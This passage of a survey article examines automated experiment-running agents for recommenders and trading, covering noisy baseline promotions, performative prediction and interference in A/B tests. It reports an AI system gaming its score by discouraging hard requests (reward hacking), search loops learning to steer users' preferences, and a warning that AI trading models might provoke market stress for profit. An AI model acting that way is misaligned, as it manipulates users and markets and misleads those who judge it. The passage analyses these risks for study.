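| A/B test | Finds free traffic and sets the parameters | Create the experiment |
| First exposure | Starts with a limited release and watches for faults | Authorize the gradual rollout |
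| Result | Recommends keeping, extending or discarding the change | Review guardrail warnings and decide on the launch |

In one case, a live result directly shaped the next candidate. AgentX tried to increase viewing time by favouring videos that people shared, saved or replayed. The first version gave every video a bonus proportional to this signal, P. Viewing time rose by only 0.021%, and the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The evaluating agent concluded that the bonus was also helping low-quality viral videos. The second version used the formula

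$$S = B\left(1 + \beta(u)\max(P-\tau,\,0)\right)$$

where S is the video's ranking score. A video now received a bonus only if P exceeded a threshold τ. The size of the bonus, β(u), depended on how active the user was, and the base score B put more emphasis on viewing time. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a video with a P of 0.2 would get no bonus. Viewing time rose by 0.071%. The second version changed three things at once, so the test can't show which of them helped. An effect this small would also need tens of millions of users per arm under the assumptions used earlier for YouTube.

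Over three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for launch. The eight successful changes to the main feed added up to a 0.561% gain in time spent in the app. That total probably overstates the lasting benefit because of the winner's curse.

AgentX also redesigns ranking models, but live users play a smaller part in that work. In a separate study, 104 of its 214 new combinations of model components beat a simplified baseline on public data. It sent 22 to live tests, where 5 had positive results and 2 qualified for launch. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which also guides its search mainly by offline prediction accuracy. Live tests come later and can raise questions for the next experiment, while people still control deployment.

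### Losing candidates reach real people

Testing a weak web page on live traffic loses sales. If a page normally converts 5.6% of visitors and a candidate converts 4.6%, showing the candidate to 2,000 people loses about 20 conversions.

Ascend limited the conversions lost to weak designs by starting close to the current page and dropping those designs early. In the education case, the tested designs converted better on average than the original page, so the site probably gained overall even during the search. To reduce losses further, Qiu and Miikkulainen used bandit algorithms, which shift traffic towards better candidates during the test. One of these, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible conversion rate for each design, based on its results so far, and shows the next visitor the design with the highest draw. In simulations, two bandit methods raised conversion rates by 5% to 10%, both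 for the best design and over the whole search.

A/B Agent relies on its judges to keep bad strategies away from users. Jiang and colleagues checked how well grades based on the same criteria matched live results. In about 87% of pairs, the strategy that later raised the core metric had a higher grade than the one that lowered it. The grades are therefore a useful filter, but the first two strategies passed the judges and then coincided with falls in most of the guardrail metrics. Those falls were small enough to be chance, and each test lasted only about a day.

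Of AgentX's 100 live tests, 90 did not lead to a launch, though many of the changes tested were probably harmless. Most of the engineers' ideas fail too, but each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, so automation exposes more people to changes that never launch. The system blocks changes that severely damage a guardrail and sends those that do moderate damage to human reviewers, who can still approve them if the gain is large enough.

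These safeguards mostly measure losses to the company. If a more insistent button leads someone to buy a product they don't need, the purchase still raises the conversion rate. A design that didn't persuade them may have served them better, even though it lost the test.

### Slow feedback, interference and novelty

Ascend took 60 days to test 111 designs, even though it tested each generation's designs in parallel. AgentX also runs experiments in parallel, and it writes code for some ideas while others are in live tests. A/B Agent limits each round to one or two days, which leaves less time for the results to stabilize.

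Running many tests at once creates conflicts over parameters. AgentX therefore gives each experiment a separate group of users and checks that the groups were similar beforehand. Of the 268 ideas rejected before coding, 64.7% needed a parameter that another experiment was using or that was unavailable for a similar reason. The team suggests checking for conflicts before the agent starts proposing ideas.

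Even when the test groups are separate, a recommendation can take sales away from another part of the app. A/B Agent therefore includes live-stream sales and sales across the whole platform among its guardrails. In the final round, platform-wide sales rose by 0.188%, with an interval from −0.38% to 0.76%. The short-video shop may be too small a part of the platform for its 4.829% gain to show up in that total, or some of the gain may have been taken from other parts of the app, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

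Short tests can also favor changes that people respond to only because they are new. Regular visitors may pay less attention to a bright search box once they are used to it. Ascend's longer searches retested the best designs over several weeks, and Miikkulainen and colleagues suggested repeating the search every few months, or running it continuously, because good designs gradually lose their advantage. AgentX sets a minimum length for each test and can extend a test if its result is unclear. A/B Agent's final test lasted less than a week, and Jiang and colleagues don't report a longer follow-up. Users could have returned goods, or bought less the following week, without affecting the score.

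None of these measures involves asking the users. Jiang and colleagues don't mention consent or whether people knew they were part of an experiment, and neither do the descriptions of live testing in *Ascend by Evolv* and *AgentX*. One AgentX project combined a user's occupation as a driver with searches for vehicle prices to infer an interest in car advertisements. The system then boosted selected advertisements, and advertising revenue rose 4.7% in the live test. The published result includes no measure of whether users wanted this.

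## NetEase's AutoLR and noisy gains that become the baseline

AgentX and A/B Agent use live results to choose their next candidates. AutoLR, which searches for better recommendation models for NetEase's gaming-community app DASHEN, uses an offline score instead, and engineers decide which candidates enter an A/B test. A noisy score therefore can't put a bad model in front of users by itself, but it can misdirect the rest of the search.

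### From proposal to launch review

In *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), language-model agents study research papers and past experiments, propose changes to a ranking model and criticize one another's proposals. An agent then writes the code. Ordinary software that the agents can't edit trains the changed model and calculates a score from offline metrics for clicks and watch time.

The software compares this score with the current baseline's and takes one of three actions:

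- **KEEP:** the gain reaches a threshold, and the changed code becomes the new baseline.
- **PACK:** the gain is smaller but still promising, so the software stores the candidate and leaves the baseline alone.
- **DISCARD:** the gain is too small, or the candidate worsens a guardrail metric beyond its limit.

Engineers choose which of the packaged candidates to A/B test. At a launch review, staff then use the offline and online results to decide whether all users should get the change.

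Several months of logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations from the app's standard and immersive-video feeds. Nine launch reviews reported positive online results. The content-consumption penetration rate rose by 0.34% to 2.06% in six of these reviews, total viewing time rose by 1.01% to 1.73% in eight, and valid content views rose in three.

Zhang and colleagues add up the gains, which gives 10.83% for viewing time, but say the sum is not a pooled estimate of AutoLR's effect. The nine records come from different tests in two feeds and lack confidence intervals. The archive doesn't show how many candidates failed their A/B tests, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also doesn't reliably link an online result to the offline evaluation that produced the candidate.

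### The KEEP ratchet

Zhang and colleagues audited a system that ran with noise calibration switched off. A single run above a fixed threshold was enough to change the baseline, and every later candidate started from the new code. They call the resulting risk the KEEP ratchet. The winner's curse usually inflates one reported result, but here a lucky result also changes what the search does next.

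Many old records don't state which threshold applied. The team therefore used 0.001 as a common reference and checked how many measured changes would have crossed it:

| | Standard feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with a measured change | 810 | 773 |
| Interquartile range (width of the middle half of the changes) | 0.00126 | 0.00120 |
| Share that crossed 0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
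| Share given KEEP | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Share given PACK | 12.6% | 7.4% |

The KEEP rates imply that the baseline changed about 70 times. The threshold is smaller than the interquartile range in both feeds, but that range combines real differences between candidates with random variation between runs, so it doesn't show how much the score would change if AutoLR trained the same code twice.

Suppose run-to-run error had a standard deviation of 0.0006 and the baseline's true score were known. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would need an error of 1.67 standard deviations to cross the 0.001 threshold. About 4.8% of such candidates would do so, almost the same as the actual crossing rate in the standard feed. But many code changes make a model worse. If each candidate lowered the true score by 0.0005, only about 0.6% would cross.

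A false KEEP can harm the search in two ways. Say a useless candidate scores 0.0012 above the baseline by luck. If the software uses that score as the new baseline, a later candidate with a real gain of 0.0015 will appear to gain only 0.0003 and will probably miss the threshold. If the software measures the accepted code again, the lucky score disappears, but the useless code remains. The log can then fill up with recorded gains of 0.001 or more while the model stays the same or gets worse.

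The archive can't show how often this happened, because it contains too few repeat runs of the same code to separate real improvements from lucky ones. The nine successful launches don't settle the question either, because engineers selected those candidates, and a search can produce nine good models along with many false KEEPs.

### Meta's variance probes

A similar project at Meta measured run-to-run variation during the search. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improved the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar. In each round, the system trained about seven candidates in parallel with a "variance probe", apparently another run of the unchanged model. A candidate had to beat that round's probe by at least 0.0005 on a weighted measure of prediction error.

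Each round trains a new baseline probe alongside the candidates, so one lucky baseline reading doesn't affect comparisons indefinitely. Training them together also helps if conditions change between rounds. The extra training was moderate, with 155 probes for 1,097 candidates.

The threshold was fairly lenient. Li and colleagues set it using the average difference between past probe runs. If that means the average gap between two runs of the same model, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 21% of candidates with no real improvement would still pass. All the candidates in a round also share one probe, so a probe that scores low by chance makes all of them look better.

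The search accepted 325 candidates, or 29.6%. If all of these gains had been real and had added up in the final model, its error would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by only 0.022. Some accepted changes never entered the final model and others probably overlapped, so we can't tell from this gap how many of the gains were false. Li and colleagues sensibly describe the acceptances as "search decisions" and judge the final model separately.

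People set the objective, redirected the agents when they got stuck, reviewed the final model and ran the online A/B test. In that test, the model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.38%. This result is better evidence than the offline total because the A/B test was not used to choose among the 1,097 candidates. The new model also made the page appear more slowly, a delay that the offline score did not include.

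### Repeat runs and stricter thresholds

Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating each candidate again before it becomes the baseline. If the system has no suitable noise estimate, it should not promote the candidate until it has one. They haven't tested either safeguard.

AutoLR's software already includes an optional threshold that rises with the noise:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{keep}},\ \lambda\hat\sigma)$$

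Here τ_keep is the fixed threshold, σ̂ is the estimated variation between runs, and λ sets how many times larger than σ̂ a gain must be. The next table compares possible rules, again assuming an error of 0.0006 and an accurately known baseline:

| Rule for KEEP | Worthless candidates kept, per 1,000 | Chance of keeping a real gain of 0.0015 | Training runs for 1,000 worthless candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
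| One run gains at least 0.001 | 48 | 80% | 1,000 |
| One run gains at least 0.0018 (λ = 3) | 1 | 31% | 1,000 |
| A run gains at least 0.001, and so does a repeat | 2 | 64% | 1,048 |
| Two runs of every candidate gain at least 0.001 on average | 9 | 88% | 2,000 |

Repeating only the apparent winners looks like the best tradeoff. It removes nearly all the false promotions with about 5% more training, though it also rejects some real gains. A higher threshold requires no extra runs but rejects far more real gains.

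However, the repeat run needs a strict threshold. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) uses the term "champion pollution" for false promotions that corrupt a shared baseline. Its system promotes a gain immediately if it exceeds twice the measured noise. A smaller gain needs a second run with a new random seed, but that run only has to beat the baseline by any amount. Even if the baseline's recorded score were accurate, this rule would promote about 26% of candidates with no real effect, compared with 50% if any apparent gain were enough. The noise estimate also comes from only three to five pairs of runs, so it could easily be wrong by a third.

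*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) also makes results from several random seeds part of its acceptance rule.

A test made up of many separate questions can use fewer of them when the result is clearer. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each comparison as a bet. The test starts with a stake of 1 and ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and halved when only the baseline is right. The candidate wins if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight correct answers on questions the baseline missed. A candidate no better than the baseline has at most a 5% chance of winning, however long the test continues.

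In experiments where no real gain was possible, a rule that accepted any higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, while this test accepted almost none. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search with 1,000 worthless candidates would still allow up to 50 false promotions on average, about as many as in the AutoLR example.

Stricter rules for accepting changes don't always lead to a better final result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes searches in which language models rewrote their own instructions and reused the same small test set. Requiring a conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 percentage points of real improvement on a question-classification task. Choosing a candidate on half of the test items and confirming it on the other half did no better overall than accepting any higher score. This may be because a lucky baseline score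 already makes the threshold stricter, so adding a formal test rejects too many candidates.

These searches compared the rules on 16 or 64 test items, while Meta scored its models on tens of thousands of examples, so the results may not apply to large recommenders. The results do show that operators should compare complete searches, because a rule that makes individual decisions more accurate may still slow the search down.

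### Test sets that survive repeated use

Repeat runs average out luck in training, but they don't correct for test examples that happen to suit a candidate, because every repeat is scored on the same examples. In a long search, the agent also learns from earlier scores and can gradually fit its proposals to the test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed limiting what the searcher learns about the held-out set. Their method compares a candidate's results on the training data and the held-out set. If the results are close, it returns only a confirmation. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which makes it harder to tailor later candidates to the held-out examples.

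*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't learn from tiny fluctuations. Zhang and colleagues compare this rule with AutoLR's threshold, but point out that a false improvement in AutoLR changes the code as well as a number on a leaderboard.

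Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, go further and tell the search only which candidate, if any, won promotion. They also limit the chance of making even one false promotion in the whole run to a chosen level α. In round t, after p earlier promotions, each of the K candidates gets this share of the permitted error:

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

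The binomial coefficient counts the ways the earlier promotions could have been spread over the rounds, and the powers of K count the candidates that could have been promoted. The method has to cover all these histories because each one could have led the search to propose different candidates.

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the share falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to about 6 × 10⁻²¹ by round 100, after five promotions. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect grows much more slowly, to about 2.6 times its original size. Still, that increase is a drawback for mature recommenders, where gains tend to get smaller as the search goes on.

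Sun and colleagues tested the method in 200-round searches on a standard classification dataset. None of its promotions were false, compared with up to 20.7% under other rules, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The test sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the guarantee assumes that these examples represent the cases that matter later.

That assumption is weaker for an app whose users and content keep changing. A gain that is real on one month's data can disappear the next month. *PEAR* (2026), which describes a search system for online shopping, deals with this by recording the conditions of each experiment and testing candidates in up to four stages: a replay of past data, a trial on copied traffic, a short online test and a longer A/B test. A candidate advances only if the confidence interval for its gain lies above zero. Two candidates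 that reached the last stage raised orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3%.

### Undoing a false promotion

Some false gains will pass any practical test, so a search also needs a way to remove them. *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that saves the old baseline before trying a major structural change. The system then adjusts the new version for several rounds and restores the old one unless the new version beats it by a set margin. For minor changes, it accepts any improvement in the validation score, however small.

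Restoring an old version is easy soon after a mistake but harder once other changes build on the mistake. At Meta, the agents removed one harmful change only after 18 later experiments had shown that it made the model worse, and Li and colleagues say the agents did not correct themselves consistently. Because the system saves every accepted change separately, engineers can at least rebuild the model step by step.

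An operator could also check for false promotions by removing one accepted change at a time and retraining the model. Doing this once for each of AutoLR's roughly 70 KEEPs would add only about 4% to the evaluations already completed. But each result would be as noisy as the run that led to the original KEEP, so identifying small gains that weren't real would take several runs per change.

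## When the environment reacts to the candidate being scored

Repeat runs and fresh test data protect a search from choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. They don't help if a score was accurate during the test but people or markets then changed in response to the winning candidate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges a risky-looking applicant a high interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the default.

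### Stable and optimal choices

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the operator's choice. If the operator deploys a model with settings θ, the data then come from a distribution D(θ). The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

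The performatively optimal choice has the lowest performative risk. A choice is performatively stable if no other choice does better on the data that it produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model on the data its deployment produces returns the same model, because no alternative scores better on those data. But the model is optimal only if no alternative would score better on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

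For example, suppose a video app shows each viewer x units of cookery videos, and z is the viewer's interest in cookery. The loss is ½x² − zx. The first term is the growing harm from crowding out other videos, and the second is the benefit of matching the viewer's interest. Seeing more cookery makes people more interested in it, so the average of z is 10 + 0.25x.

At first the app shows no cookery, so average interest is 10 and the best choice looks like x = 10. Once the app makes that change, interest rises to 12.5, so the next choice is 12.5. The one after that is 13.1, and the sequence settles at the stable point, 13.3, where the loss is about −89.

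To find the optimal point, put the viewers' reaction into the loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - (10 + 0.25x)\,x = 0.25x^2 - 10x$$

This loss is lowest at x = 20, where it is −100. Repeated retraining would move away from this point even if it started there. At x = 20, average interest is 15, and with interest fixed at 15, the best choice appears to be x = 15, with a loss of −112.5. But after the app switches to 15, interest falls to 13.75 and the actual loss is −93.75, which is worse than at x = 20.

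A search that compares candidates in a frozen environment, such as a replay of old logs, therefore moves toward 13.3. A search that deploys each candidate and scores it only after viewers adjust can find 20, without knowing the formula for their reaction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several approaches to finding the performative optimum, including derivative-free methods, which use only scores, as a generate-and-test loop does.

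### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the largest shift in the data for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. In the cookery example, ε is 0.25 and the other two are 1, so each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter. If each unit of cookery raised interest by 1.25 instead, the choices would go 10, 22.5, 38.1 and keep growing.

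The two points are also close together when the reaction is weak. They are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data.

Retraining may never settle if a small change in the prediction can abruptly change the outcome. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. An operator who keeps retraining on the latest outcomes alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

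*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers such cases. It proves convergence to stability for any form of reaction, as long as the learning algorithm has vanishing regret, meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The stable result can be a mixture of models, from which the operator draws one at random. In the example above, an operator could switch at random between predicting 0.5 and predicting slightly less. Half of the outcomes would then be 1, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on those data than 0.5.

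This guarantee applies to the stable point, so it doesn't help a search find the optimal one. Reaching the stable point may also take many rounds of deployment. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to use fewer, since deploying a model often costs far more than collecting data. Using fewer is especially important for a discovery system if each deployment means several weeks of live testing.

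Proofs and a simulation support the original theorem. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records in the simulation, but they used a formula to determine how applicants would change their applications in response to the bank's model. Neither the proofs nor the simulation shows how strongly real borrowers, viewers or traders react, and ε is usually unknown.

### Scores that reward changing people

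The better result at x = 20 comes entirely from changing the viewers' interest. If their interest stayed at 13.3, showing 20 units would give a loss of −67, which is worse than the stable point's −89. But showing 20 units also raises their interest, which lowers the loss by 33 to −100, the best result overall.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls these two parts learning and steering. Learning finds a better choice for people as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour that suits the operator. The paper says that choosing a model by A/B test can benefit from steering, because the score includes people's reactions. The score doesn't show whether a gain came from learning or steering. More interest in cookery is probably harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same for gambling adverts.

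A search can pick up this incentive even when the learners inside it are built to ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* using population-based training, an evolutionary method. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

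In one test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The learners trained only on the current reward, so they should have defected, and without the evolutionary outer loop they almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated. The outer loop copied the learners with higher rewards, and these tended to be the ones that had cooperated earlier.

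In this test, cooperation stands for any behaviour that gives up some reward now to make the environment more rewarding later, even if that behaviour is undesirable. For example, a recommender might show slightly less relevant videos that make viewers easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues then tried the same method on a simulated news recommender, scored by how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal depending on whether they liked what they saw. The outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and smaller shifts when it was below.

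The team tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that improved its surroundings would leave the benefit to the next one. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most versions of the game, but it did not work well in the news recommender. Making learners short-sighted isn't a complete fix either. In three of five runs of another learning method, with no outer loop, a short-sighted learner still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperating coincided with high rewards.

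These experiments show that an evolutionary loop can reveal the incentive, but not how strong it is in practice, because the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation. YouTube's search similarly runs ordinary training on logs inside a loop that uses live metrics.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another maximized engagement over the whole series of recommendations.

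The team scored the users' choices by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two scores are low if the recommender has led people to content they would not otherwise have valued. They also trained versions of the recommender that had to do well on all three scores, which penalizes it for changing tastes in unusual ways.

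| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender scored highest on engagement and worst on the other two measures. The penalty raised the sum of its three scores from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut engagement by 30%, to below the simpler recommender's level. A company that judged its product by engagement would probably not accept that loss. The higher sum is partly to be expected, since the penalized recommender trained on all three scores.

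An operator can't read people's tastes directly, so the team also trained a model of the users from their past choices and used it in place of the real dynamics. A penalized recommender trained this way did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. But the simulated users followed a known choice rule, and a company would have to guess the rule for real users. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on the incentive to shift users' preferences.

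Deciding which changes are unwanted is harder. Random recommendations are a rough substitute for having no recommender, and people can change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a strong argument. The penalty would discourage some of those changes too.

Steering can also make a better candidate look worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two language models, one old and one new, that draft emails. For routine emails, both write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent. For difficult emails, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Each model starts with 100 users, who all request routine emails. Users who get an excellent draft request a difficult email next, those who get a usable but not excellent draft request another routine one, and the rest leave.

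In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The old model succeeds on 83.3% of its requests and the new model on 72.2%, which brings their averages over both rounds to 86.65% and 81.1%. An A/B test would therefore favour the old model, even though the new one is at least as good at both tasks.

The reverse is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its average by discouraging difficult requests. Li recommends reporting which tasks users attempted and how well the model did on each. In this example, that breakdown would immediately show why the new model's average was lower. Such a breakdown is harder to produce when nobody knows in advance which kinds of task to separate.

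### Small tests and full rollouts

An A/B test can capture individual users' reactions if it runs long enough. But it can miss reactions that depend on how many people receive the candidate, because most of the market still has the current version.

Suppose a holiday rental site has 1,000 listings and 500 guests who will each make one booking. The site tests a design that highlights half of the listings. The highlighted listings get 300 bookings and the others get 200, so the test shows a 50% gain. If the site then highlights every listing, it still gets 500 bookings. The design only moved bookings from one group to the other, an effect called interference.

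In this case the site could randomize guests instead, so that each guest sees either every listing highlighted or none. But if rooms were scarce, guests who saw the highlights could take rooms that the control group would have booked. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) shows that whether it is better to randomize guests or listings depends on the balance of supply and demand.

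Researchers have measured interference in real markets. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) used experiments on Airbnb, including one that raised guest fees for some listings. Interference accounted for at least 32.6% of an estimated effect. In an auction experiment by Blake and Coey, cited in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020), interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two. The same paper cites simulations by Fradkin in which tests of search and recommendation algorithms overestimated the effect by 50%.

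One remedy is to give every listing in a cluster of similar listings the same version, so that close competitors are in the same group. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports that this reduced the bias by up to 62% in a simulation based on Airbnb data. But it also made the estimates much noisier, which would worsen the winner's curse in a search that compares many candidates.

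The bias doesn't always change the decision. If a test measures a 3% gain from a change that really adds 2%, the platform is still right to launch it. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) examines how interference affects launch decisions as well as estimates. A discovery loop is probably more vulnerable than a single launch decision, because it also ranks candidates against one another. If one design creates new bookings and another takes a larger number of bookings from the control group, the second can win and become the parent of the next round. A/B Agent's guardrail on platform-wide sales can reveal when sales moved between parts of the app, but not when a shopper with the new version bought the last item before someone in the control group could.

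Suppliers react to a rollout too. Hardt and colleagues describe video creators who change the length, type or description of their videos to suit a ranking algorithm. If a ranking that favours long videos reaches only 1% of viewers, creators have little to gain from making longer ones. They have much more to gain after a full launch, so a test at 1% cannot measure the full launch's effect, however many viewers it includes.

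### Trading strategies

When the candidate is a trading strategy, the market reacts to it directly, because every purchase needs a seller and large orders move the price. Developers usually score a strategy with a backtest, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned.

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve Bitcoin trading strategies. Every minute, a strategy could place one order at a chosen price. The simulator filled the whole order if the recorded price passed that level during the next minute. The score was the profit in 2024, after subtracting fees and the estimated cost of moving the price (market impact). The team then tested each winner on prices from January to October 2025.

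| What the search could change | Profit in 2024, used as the score | Profit in 2025, held out | Amount traded in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original strategy) | $83,000 | $47,000 | $0.5 billion |
| The position to aim for | $533,000 | $271,000 | $3.3 billion |
| How to place orders | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | $10.3 billion |
| Both | $973,000 | $473,000 | $4.4 billion |
| Both, plus the inputs to the price forecast | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | $7.3 billion |

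The held-out period was shorter, so these totals exaggerate the decline. The most profitable strategy made about 70% as much per day in 2025 as in 2024. The strategy in the last row kept only about half of its daily profit, which suggests more overfitting.

The impact charge prevents a search from winning just by trading ever larger amounts. In the team's model, the price moves with the square root of the trade's size, so the total cost grows with the size to the power 1.5. If the original trades earn F before impact and cost I in impact, trades k times as large have a profit of

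$$kF - k^{1.5}I$$

If F is $100 and I is $20, the original profit is $80. Trades four times as large make $240. Profit peaks at about $370 when trades are 11 times their original size and falls to zero at 25 times. Kvasiuk and colleagues found that the evolved strategies made 1.2 to 2.9 times as much on the held-out data as versions of the original strategy with larger trades, so larger trades don't explain all of the gains.

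The impact charge only subtracts money at the end. The recorded prices stay the same, and no other trader notices or copies the strategy. The most profitable strategy traded about $28 million a day, or 1.4% of the model's assumed daily volume. On a real exchange, orders totaling that much might fill only partly and could prompt competitors to change their prices.

The held-out year tests for luck and overfitting but not for the market's reaction to the strategy, because the 2025 prices also come from a market in which the strategy never traded. Kvasiuk and colleagues note that a successful strategy erodes its own advantage when someone deploys it, and that their results do not transfer directly to live trading. They haven't tried the strategies live, so how much the results would differ is unknown. A small live trial would not fully show the difference either, because under the square-root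 model, trades 100 times as large cost ten times as much per dollar traded.

Many similar strategies could together affect the market even if each one is small. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making price shocks larger. The Bank also says, in a passage quoted in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It presents both the herding and this steering of the market as possible future risks. The Bank is now working on simulations of herding among trading agents, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, and may study how the agents' objectives could take account of public policy.

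### Measuring an operator's influence

A penalty like Carroll and colleagues' limits what a search can gain from steering. Another approach is to measure how much steering an operator could do in the first place. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d(b_i,\,b_i^{f})\right]$$

Here n is the number of people affected, and f is any change the firm could make. Person i's behaviour is b_i now and b_i^f after change f, and d measures how far apart the two are. P is therefore the average change in behaviour under the most influential f. If the behaviour is daily viewing of one type of video, and the most influential ranking would change it by an average of 12 minutes, P is 12 minutes.

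Hardt and colleagues proved that low performative power limits the benefit of steering. A firm that trains only on existing data does worse than the performative optimum by at most 4LP, where L again bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound can be very loose. In the cookery example, with a maximum of 20 units, it allows a gain of 267 over the stable point, while the real gain is 11. The bound is more useful for showing that a firm has almost no influence than for estimating how much a powerful firm could gain.

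In a model of a market, personalization increases performative power and competition reduces it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, performative power can fall to zero because people leave a firm that makes demands on them. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, since a viewer who switches may lose subscriptions and recommendations based on past viewing.

An outside researcher can estimate a minimum value for P without access to the recommendation algorithm. If swapping the first two items on a page changes what people choose, the firm has at least that much influence, provided that one viewer's choices don't affect another's. But this measures immediate choices, and a person who clicks on the top item hasn't necessarily developed a new taste. An average can also hide large effects on a few people, since a change of 100 minutes for 1% of viewers gives the same average as a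 change of one minute for everyone.

### Evidence from deployed searches

Interference in marketplace tests and the effect of display position are well documented on real platforms, but the evidence that an evolutionary search will learn to change people's preferences comes from simulations. Published results of live searches at YouTube and Kuaishou show changes in viewing, sales and similar metrics. These metrics could rise because the recommendations suit people better, because people's preferences have changed, or both.

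An operator could separate these explanations by ending an A/B test and giving both groups the same recommender for a few weeks. If the groups still behave differently, the candidate has changed its users, at least temporarily. To look for market-wide reactions, the operator could launch the candidate to everyone in some cities and no one in others, then compare the difference between cities with the result of the original small test. Both checks take too long to run on every candidate, but they would be practical for the few recommended for launch.

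## Which scorers discovery systems used from 2023 to 2026

The searches at YouTube and Kuaishou learn from live users, but both companies run enormous apps and may not be typical. The table below therefore lists them with other discovery systems from 2023 to 2026, 25 in all.

### How to classify a system

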